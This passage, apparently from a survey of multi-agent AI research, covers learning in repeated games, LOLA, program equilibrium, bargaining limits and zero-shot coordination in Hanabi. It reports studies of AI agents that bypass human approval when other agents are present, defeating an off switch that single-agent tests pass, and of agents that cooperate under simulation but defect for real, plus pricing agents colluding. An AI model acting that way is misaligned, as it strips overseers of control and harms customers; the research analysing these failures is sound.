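The proof relies on the matcher giving some probability to the mismatcher's actual strategy from the start. Suppose he follows a deterministic strategy to which she initially gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. Her probability for the whole sequence of coins he shows can then never fall below 1 in 1,000. Each time she gives the coin he shows next a probability of one half or less, her probability for the sequence at least halves. Ten halvings would take it below 1 in 1,000, so she can be this unsure at most nine times in the game.

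The theorem assumes that the players know their own payoffs and see every past action. It guarantees good forecasts of what happens, but not of what would have followed from actions nobody took. It also doesn't identify which equilibrium the players will reach.

It is difficult to ensure that each player assigns even a small positive probability to the opponent's strategy. That strategy is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs, so the list of strategies each player considers has to include the other's best response. One of the few simple lists that work comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

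| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **First player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one set of strategies consists of all those that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to use a strategy from this set does best with one from the same set, and two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this no longer holds when the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Against an opponent who might be playing tit-for-tat, it can be better to return to cooperation after a defection, which no strategy in the original set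 does.

Adding the missing strategy doesn't help, because it changes what the opponent should believe and therefore the opponent's best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this circular dependency the core of the problem. Solving it requires a list of strategies that already contains the best responses to itself.

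John Nachbar proved in 1997 that many natural lists can't have this property. Suppose the matcher's best response to her beliefs is a deterministic strategy that the mismatcher considers possible. If the lists allow simple changes such as swapping heads and tails, her list must include an opponent who always shows the opposite of what she shows. She loses every round against him. But if she can learn to predict anyone on her list, she would learn to predict him and start winning, which is a contradiction. So the players can't have learning, the swaps and best responses that are on the lists all at once. Nachbar's result also needs a condition called purity, which requires that for every randomising strategy on a list, the list also has a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one takes with at least some minimum probability.

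Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each payoff. A rational player of matching pennies tosses a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. After the random change, an exact tie has probability zero, so both players choose deterministically. If they could predict each other, the one about to lose would switch her choice, so they can't both act rationally and learn to predict each other.

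### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues avoid both results with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Given a program and a probability p, the oracle returns whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may also call the oracle, which can lead to paradox. For example, a program could use the oracle to find which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. The oracle can still answer consistently by choosing at random with equal probability, because the program then produces each output half the time. The definition allows the oracle to randomise only when the true probability equals p or the program may never finish.

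The list contains every strategy that a program with access to this oracle can play. This includes every computable strategy, such as tit-for-tat. It also includes the best responses to beliefs about the list itself, for two reasons. First, a program with the oracle can form a weighted average of all the strategies on the list, so a player's beliefs never require anything outside it. Second, a player can choose between heads and tails by asking the oracle a single question. The player asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2 has a probability above one half of doing so, where V(heads) and V(tails) are the expected values of the two choices, scaled between 0 and 1. The player shows heads if the oracle answers yes and tails if it answers no. If the values are equal, the oracle answers at random, so the player chooses at random.

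Nachbar's proof doesn't apply because the list contains randomising strategies without a deterministic companion. Foster and Young's proof doesn't apply because the list is countable and so can't accommodate arbitrary real changes in payoffs. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, later wrote that that paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supplied the missing proof and showed that players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

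Players who don't know what game they are in can still get stuck. In one of the 2016 paper's examples, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, and both players could do better. Neither tries anything else, because each started out nearly certain that any departure from its habit would bring zero reward forever. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game, if all agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response tends to 1.

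Nobody can build the oracle, though a program can approximate one ever more closely, with no measure of how close it has come. The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is harder to defend. Many sets of mutual expectations can be consistent, and the oracle selects one for all players, which is much like giving them a convention before they start. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or subagents within one system.

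### Two learners chasing each other

Practical agents mostly learn by reinforcement, shifting their policy toward actions that have earned more reward. The usual algorithms assume that the agent's environment keeps behaving the same way. This assumption fails when the environment includes another learning agent, whose behavior changes as it learns. The game of matching pennies shows what can go wrong.

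Let u be the matcher's probability of showing heads minus one half, and v the same for the mismatcher. Her expected payoff is 4uv and his is −4uv. A gradient learner changes its policy in the direction that would raise its payoff fastest if the other stayed still. With step size δ, the two learners update as follows:

u → u + 4δv

v → v − 4δu

At the equilibrium, where both are zero, neither learner moves. Anywhere else, they circle it. When he favours heads, she shifts toward heads, so he shifts toward tails, she follows, and he shifts back. Each step also multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16δ². If δ is 0.05, the distance grows by about 2% a step, so the learners spiral outward until they play nearly pure heads or tails, which makes them easy to exploit.

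Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner that takes the other's learning into account. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take one ordinary gradient step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies and V₁ and V₂ the expected payoffs, that step is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the opponent's step size. The LOLA agent tries to raise its payoff after the step, which for a small step is approximately

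V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The opponent's step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and ignoring the effect of θ₁ on the last factor, gives the update

θ₁ → θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first added term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much the agent gains from a change in the opponent's policy by how much the agent can affect that change. In matching pennies, this second term is −16δηu for the matcher and −16δηv for the mismatcher, which pulls both toward the equilibrium. With both step sizes at 0.05, their distance from the equilibrium now shrinks by about 2% a step. The matcher still gains by exploiting a mismatcher who favours heads, but LOLA also accounts for how he will exploit her once she favours heads too.

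Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on repeated games, with policies that depend on the last round. In matching pennies, ordinary learners never settled on the equilibrium, while LOLA agents did 98.8% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round over 50 training runs, almost complete defection. LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. In all these tests, the agents knew the payoffs and the opponent's policy exactly. The researchers also used a grid game where agents collect coins and harm each other by taking the wrong colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read the opponent's policy, and about 60% when they had to infer it from behaviour.

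LOLA was an important step, but like a level-1 player, it assumes its opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner and tries to shape it, without adapting to being shaped. This inconsistency may also explain why LOLA can push agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learning would keep. *LOQA* (2024) describes several repairs, including a blend of LOLA with a more stable method and a version that removes the inconsistency. An agent could also assume a cleverer opponent, but when Foerster and colleagues gave one agent a second-order version of LOLA, it did slightly worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did.

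### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how theorists usually separate an agent from its environment. A conventional agent predicts its environment and treats its own policy as separate from it. But other agents in that environment are predicting the agent, so it can model them properly only if it also models itself. The researchers therefore define embedded agents, which predict their own future actions along with everything else.

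Such an agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will do. Two copies of one language model are likely to answer the same question in the same way, so if one copy is inclined to cooperate, that is evidence that the other will too. With the payoffs above, suppose the agent assigns probability q to its opponent making the same choice it does. Its expected payoff is −q − 3(1 − q) if it cooperates and −2q if it defects. Cooperation is better whenever q is above three quarters, and for an exact copy q is close to 1. In classical game theory, defection is still the rational choice against an exact copy, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory, and they still disagree about which is rational.

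The paper defines equilibria for agents that reason in the first way, and proves that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective version of them. Each agent's policy is then best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely its choices match the others'. These beliefs can be wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a stranger for its twin will cooperate and may get −3.

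Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth with an ideal predictor that can reason about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. It favours simple worlds, and worlds with similar agents count as simple because one short description can cover several agents. Like the reflective oracle, it shows that mutual prediction can be consistent in principle. The researchers regard it as a standard for practical systems to aim at. They think it applies naturally to language-model agents, because these already predict both the text they receive and the text they produce.

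### Learning about a partner during the game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without telling agents how their opponents learn. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In half of the games, a network played another learning network, and in the other half it played a randomly chosen fixed strategy that reacted only to the previous round. The networks had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

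The networks learned to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner, or if the researchers told them who the opponent was. They therefore learned to cooperate only when they had to identify the opponent during the game.

The researchers studied the process in steps to find out why. A network trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent's strategy and respond well within a single game. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, which here means rewarding the frozen network just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. Finally, they trained two extorting networks against each other. Each made the other more cooperative, both within games and through further training, so the two moved toward cooperation.

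Adapting to a partner can make an agent easier to exploit, and in this experiment that weakness helped lead to cooperation. The same network adapts quickly within a game and slowly through training, so the method doesn't need the separate classes of naive and sophisticated learners that some earlier methods required. Weis and colleagues expect the method to extend to large language models, which also adapt within a conversation and train on varied behaviour. So far the evidence comes from small networks in one game with two actions.

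Agents with a shared goal face a milder version of the same problem. In *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), two agents in a cooking game have to settle on one of three recipes without talking. If each keeps adjusting to the other, they may never agree. *NestRL* follows the interactive POMDP and builds up its agents one level at a time. Level-0 agents follow fixed recipes, level-1 agents train against them, and a level-2 agent trains against level-1 agents that no longer change.

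The level-1 agents learned to wait, choosing a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 agent learned to choose first, and did so in 79.6% of games. With new level-1 partners, it completed a dish 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an agent of the same design that had trained only with fixed partners. Five other designs also improved when Biswas and colleagues trained them the same way. By contrast, agents that had learned together succeeded every time with their training partner but only 18.75% of the time with others.

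The new partners came from the same kind of training as the old ones, so this test favours the method. In a less predictable trial with 25 people, teams with the level-2 agent delivered 79.6% of dishes, against 52.0% with the best competing agent. The competing agent had its original training, so the trial can't separate the effect of the nested levels from that of the agent's design.

### How deep a model needs to be

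These results give some support to the view that real agents need only shallow models of each other. Biswas and colleagues stopped at two levels partly because studies suggest that people's reasoning about others is limited too. Weis and colleagues' networks had no explicit model of anyone's beliefs, and a deeper version of LOLA brought no benefit. In the cooking game, the distinction that mattered most was between a partner that follows its own plan and one that will follow yours. Depth alone doesn't settle who leads, though, because two level-1 agents may both wait and two level-2 agents may both try to go first.

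The case for shallow models is weaker when goals conflict. A level-2 matcher loses every round to a level-3 mismatcher, and the frozen network lost most of the gains to an opponent that had learned how it adapts. An agent with a shallow model can sometimes protect itself without a deeper one. In matching pennies, it can toss a coin and break even on average against any opponent, although it then wins nothing from a predictable one. An agent gives up more to protect itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting guarantees it at least −2 a round, but it loses the chance of the −1 that each player would get if both cooperated.

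## Theory of agents with different goals

Two players can reason perfectly, predict each other correctly and still reach a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
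| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As before, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Better prediction wouldn't help, because each already knows what the other will do. Promising to cooperate wouldn't help either, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

### Repeated play

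Players have more reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ can reflect impatience or the chance of a next round. Suppose also that both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever.

A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

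3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The threat is credible because once both players defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

The argument holds only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know that it is round 100, they will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. The players also have to observe each other's moves correctly. If one of them mistakes cooperation for defection in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts only about 100 rounds on average. A milder threat, to defect for two rounds and then cooperate again, lets cooperation resume after such mistakes but requires a discount factor of at least 0.62. Permanent defection from the start is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

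The same logic sustains collusion. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both keep their prices high and 1 if both charge low prices, while a seller who undercuts alone earns 5. The same threat can keep prices high, at customers' expense, without the sellers exchanging a message. Pricing programs have done this in experiments. Resetting prices daily also helps sustain collusion, because an interest rate of 5% a year implies a daily discount factor of about 0.9999. More competitors make collusion harder. If n sellers share the profits equally, and any of them could take the whole market for a day by undercutting slightly, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten sellers.

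### Bargaining with private information

Players in the prisoner's dilemma know all the payoffs, but bargainers usually don't. Suppose one agent is selling a used machine that is worth c to its owner, and another is buying for someone who values it at v. Each agent knows its own number, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. They should trade whenever v is greater than c. If they always did, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6, or about $167, counting meetings without a trade as zero.

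Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can achieve this if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them. The theorem applies whenever the two numbers are independent and vary continuously over overlapping ranges. Each agent can gain by misstating its number. To make honesty each agent's best strategy and still complete every worthwhile trade, the buyer would have to pay only c and the seller would have to receive v. Somebody else would have to supply the difference, which averages 1/6, as much as the entire gain from trade.

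In a simple procedure without a subsidy, both agents name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the good at v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller whose cost is c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4.

The buyer's bid, b, balances two effects. Raising b slightly wins a few extra trades, each worth v − b. It also raises the price, by half as much, in every trade the buyer would have made anyway. The seller's asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, so the effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula follows in the same way. If the machine is worth $600 to the buyer and $400 to the seller, the buyer bids $483 and the seller asks for $517, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of $200.

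The bid reaches the asking price only if v is at least c + 1/4. For a positive difference d = v − c, the probability density is 1 − d, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, = 9/64

That is about 84% of the maximum possible gain of 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure does better in this case. The agents complete only 56% of worthwhile trades, but the trades they miss are the least valuable. A fixed price of $500, which each side can only accept or refuse, gives neither side a reason to lie and captures 75% of the possible gain.

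More intelligent agents wouldn't do better, since the theorem already assumes that both agents calculate perfectly. Proof of what the machine is worth to each side would help, but a buyer who values the machine highly has little reason to provide that proof.

### Committing, and committing first

Agents that know everything about each other can still miss a deal that both want, because one of them can't commit to keeping its side. Suppose the buyer and seller know what the machine is worth to each other and agree on $500, but the buyer has to pay first. Once the seller has the money, it would be $400 better off keeping the machine than handing it over. The buyer foresees this and doesn't pay, so each misses a gain of $100.

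A contract solves the problem if a court will enforce it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes contracts as conditional commitments, in which each party commits to perform if the other does. Conditional commitments can also harm outsiders. If every shop promises to match a competitor's lower price, a shop gains no customers by undercutting the others, and the monopoly price becomes each shop's best choice whatever the others charge.

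The ability to commit also gives each agent a reason to commit first. In the earlier example, two drivers prefer different sides of the road, and each gets 2 for passing on his favourite side, 1 for passing on the other and 0 for a crash. A driver who visibly locks his steering wheel toward his favourite side gets 2, because the other driver then does best to give way, but if both lock their wheels, they crash.

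Suppose that if two drivers both leave their steering wheels free, they toss a coin to decide which side to drive on and get an average payoff of 1.5 each. Each driver must choose whether to lock his wheel without knowing the other's choice. Locking is better only if the other driver leaves his wheel free. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver locks his wheel with probability 1/3. They then crash one time in nine and average only 1.33, so both would be better off if neither could lock his wheel.

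### Programs that read each other's code

Software can make a commitment visible, because an agent's owner can publish its code. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the program deciding its donations. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

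*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs then cooperate and each player gets 3. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game has only one round. Preston McAfee had described such a program in 1984.

Tennenholtz proved that the method works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point can be made an equilibrium. Each player submits a program that plays its part if all the programs match and punishes any player whose program differs.

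The weakness is that the programs cooperate only if their text is identical. An extra space in one program makes both defect, and so does a rewording such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", even though it means the same thing. Owners who write their programs independently are very unlikely to produce the same text.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can base its decision on what the other program will do rather than on how its code is written. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues published a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

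Two copies of this program cooperate, even though they seem bound to wait for each other forever. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The program is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will. Its opponent is the copy, so "if P has a proof, then P is true" follows directly from the code. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof, which both copies find, so they cooperate.

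*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes an easier variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell. The program searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will cooperate too. Against a copy of itself, the proof is immediate, because "it cooperates" and "its opponent cooperates" are the same claim.

No program can search through every possible proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two programs still cooperate when each checks only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. The programs don't need the same limit.

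### Cooperation by simulation

The obvious alternative to a proof is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, they call each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop with a small probability ε of cooperating without looking. Otherwise the program runs its opponent and copies the result. When program A meets program B and both follow this rule, the game goes like this:

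1. A draws a random number. With probability ε it cooperates and stops. Otherwise it runs B, with A's code as input.
2. The simulated B draws its own random number. With probability ε it returns "cooperate". Otherwise it runs A, and the calls continue in the same way.
3. The chance that n draws in a row all lead to another call is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. With probability 1, some program eventually stops.
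4. That program returns "cooperate". The program that called it copies the answer, and so does each caller above it, until A itself cooperates.

The average number of draws is 1/ε, which is 20 if ε is 0.05. At that value, only about 0.6% of games need more than 100 draws. B goes through the same steps, so both programs always cooperate, even though each draw has only a small chance of unconditional cooperation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulated choice in place of the opponent's last move.

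The other player can't gain by submitting a less cooperative program, as long as ε is small. Suppose that player's program cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs above, the other player's expected payoff is 1 + 4x − p − px, which is highest at p = 1 whenever ε is at most 1/3. If ε is 0.05, a program that always defects earns 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates.

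Oesterheld later proved that this program also cooperates with the proof-searching ones. It either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so whenever a proof-searching program cooperates, it does too. Owners can therefore choose different methods and still cooperate, which the identical-copy program doesn't allow.

Simulation is harder to use with more than two players. With three, each simulation has to run two other programs, so it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and runs the other programs on lists with at least the first number removed. Every simulation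 then has a smaller count than its caller, and a program with a count of zero stops at once. The paper proves that such programs can support any feasible result that gives every player more than their threat point, whereas simulation-based programs without a shared list can't support all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

### Limits of open code

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither owner gains by changing only their own program. Other equilibria are lopsided. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, with each program set to defect if the other changes. The first player then averages 1.8 and the second 3.8, and both prefer this to the 1 they would get from mutual defection. Each owner would prefer to get the 3.8, but if both submit programs that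 defect unless their own side gets it, both programs defect, as can happen when both drivers race to commit.

Existing AI agents are also hard to interpret. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that the proof-based work is best seen as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons to trust each other. Nobody knows whether anything like Löb's theorem holds when those reasons fall short of proof.

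Simulating an agent requires a copy that runs, but not an understanding of its network. The agent's owner may refuse to provide a copy, as trading firms generally would, or may provide a different model from the one it deploys. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, it could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

Superficial checks are easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winner had included such words in its own code and defected anyway.

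### Agents that accept an off switch only when alone

Differences between agents can also weaken human control over them. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that is unsure whether an action would be good or bad can take the action, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If the agent expects the person to judge correctly, waiting is at least as good as the other two options, because the person will block the action if it is harmful and otherwise allow it.

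If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a confident agent may prefer not to wait. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) derive the exact threshold in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits as long as |μ| is at most σ²/(2β).

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. An agent that acts launches its campaign without letting the manager stop it. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, and σ and β are both 1. The limit for waiting is therefore 0.5, so each agent alone would wait, though only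 just. The table gives what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent is switched off, the other prefers to wait. But if the second agent waits, the first slightly prefers to act. If the first acts, the second prefers to act too, and both acting is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. Both agents expect a lower payoff from acting together than from waiting together. An agent that waits risks the manager mistakenly running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

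The limit's failure to protect the manager can be explained by a rule in the paper. When the second agent acts, the first bases its decision on how much its own campaign would change the total, which here is 0.4 times the first campaign's value minus 0.4 times the second's. The first agent expects this change to be 0.384, but the variance of the change is only 0.32, so the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16 and the agent is far too confident to wait. If the values of the two campaigns simply added up, the second campaign would cancel out of the calculation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in that case, agents that wait when alone also wait together.

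The result assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, don't learn and know each other's beliefs. It also assumes a single overseer who knows the true values but chooses partly at random. If the overseer never made mistakes, waiting could never be worse for either agent. Strictly, the agents don't have different goals, since both receive the same actual payoff, but their opposite beliefs about the campaigns have much the same effect. The researchers report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values. This shows that the problem doesn't depend on one formula, but it doesn't show how often real agents would meet its conditions.

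In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example of openly competing agents that falls outside their main model. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each system does better to wait unless it thinks the probability that the other will act is above two thirds, so the outcome depends on what the systems expect of each other.

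Testing each agent alone would miss the problem in both examples. An inspector who tested either agent with the other turned off would see it wait for approval and would pass it. To predict what the agents would do together, the inspector would also need to know how their actions combine and what each believes about the other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) argues that tests of single agents may reveal the same worrying behaviour but can't show how a group will develop. He found in August 2026 that system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, included almost no tests of agents in groups.

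## Game experiments on coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

An agent can also pass a test with one partner and fail with the next. This often happens to agents trained by self-play, in which they practise only with copies of themselves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using a game with ten levers.

Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If both choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 every time. One pair might settle on the fourth lever and another on the seventh, so when agents from separate pairs meet, they match only about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do far better if both chose the tenth lever, the only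 one with a different reward. Self-play never leads agents to choose it, because with a familiar partner a lever worth 1 point is always better.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the stranger might choose it too. Suppose the stranger picks it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine levers at random. Choosing the 0.9 lever then has an expected score of 0.9q, and choosing any other lever has an expected score of (1 − q)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above about 11%.

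Zero-shot coordination is the general problem of getting separately developed agents to work together the first time they meet. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Success in cross-play is only a minimum requirement, because the runs normally use the same training method.

### Hanabi and other-play

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outward, so only the partner can see them. The players try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three misplayed cards end the game, and researchers usually score that as zero. Because hints are scarce, players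 give them extra meanings. For example, two partners might agree to name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, so that "green" also means "play it".

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, found that policies learned by self-play were unreliable with unfamiliar teammates. To measure this, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one leading method, varying only the network's design and random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

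Their remedy, other-play, changes what the agent practises with. If J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat alike, the agent maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a habit of choosing the fourth earns only 0.11 even in training. The 0.9 lever stays where it is and earns 0.9. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them separately for each player. An agent then can't learn that red in particular means "discard". Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Combined with an extra training task, predicting which cards are playable, it reached 22.07, compared with 17.65 for the extra task alone.

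Other-play requires a designer to list the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on labels. One agent trained this way used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled. Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule for all developers to adopt, but their proof was informal. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) restates the problem precisely as choosing one algorithm to recommend to every player of a random game without labels.

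### Off-belief learning

Another remedy controls how an agent interprets its partner's actions. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train an agent to treat its partner's past actions as random, while expecting sensible play from now on. If the partner hints that a card is green, the agent infers only that the card is green.

To test the idea, they introduced the cat-and-dog game that Gemini 3 Pro played in the earlier example. Alice, who sees the animal, can signal to Bob with the light for free, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then earns the pair 10 points with a correct guess, loses 10 with a wrong one, or declines to guess for 0.5. Ten self-play agents all learned to signal with the light, but about half used it to mean "dog" and half "cat", so when paired with each other they scored 10 or −10 depending on whether their codes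 matched. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random and declines to guess, so signalling scores only 0.5. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair scores 5. All the agents trained with off-belief learning learned to remove the wall. A level-1 player, which best responds to a completely random partner, ends the game for 1 point because it expects Bob to guess randomly even when he can see the animal.

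Off-belief learning can be repeated in levels. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it, which brings conventions back one step at a time. In Hanabi, level-1 agents used no conventions and scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has a single solution, so separate training runs should reach the same policy. The proof requires players to take turns. When two players move at once in a single round, like the drivers on the narrow road, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. The method also needs a simulator for replaying imagined situations and a partner who interprets actions in a similar way.

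In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) used these levels to measure human conventions. They calculated from the hints and visible cards how often a played card should fail, and compared this with the actual failure rate. Players who share conventions succeed more often than the calculation predicts. On the conventions that people and the agents both used, people did no better than level 2. People also relied on conventions earlier and later in the game than the agents, which used them mostly in the middle.

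### Practising with many partners

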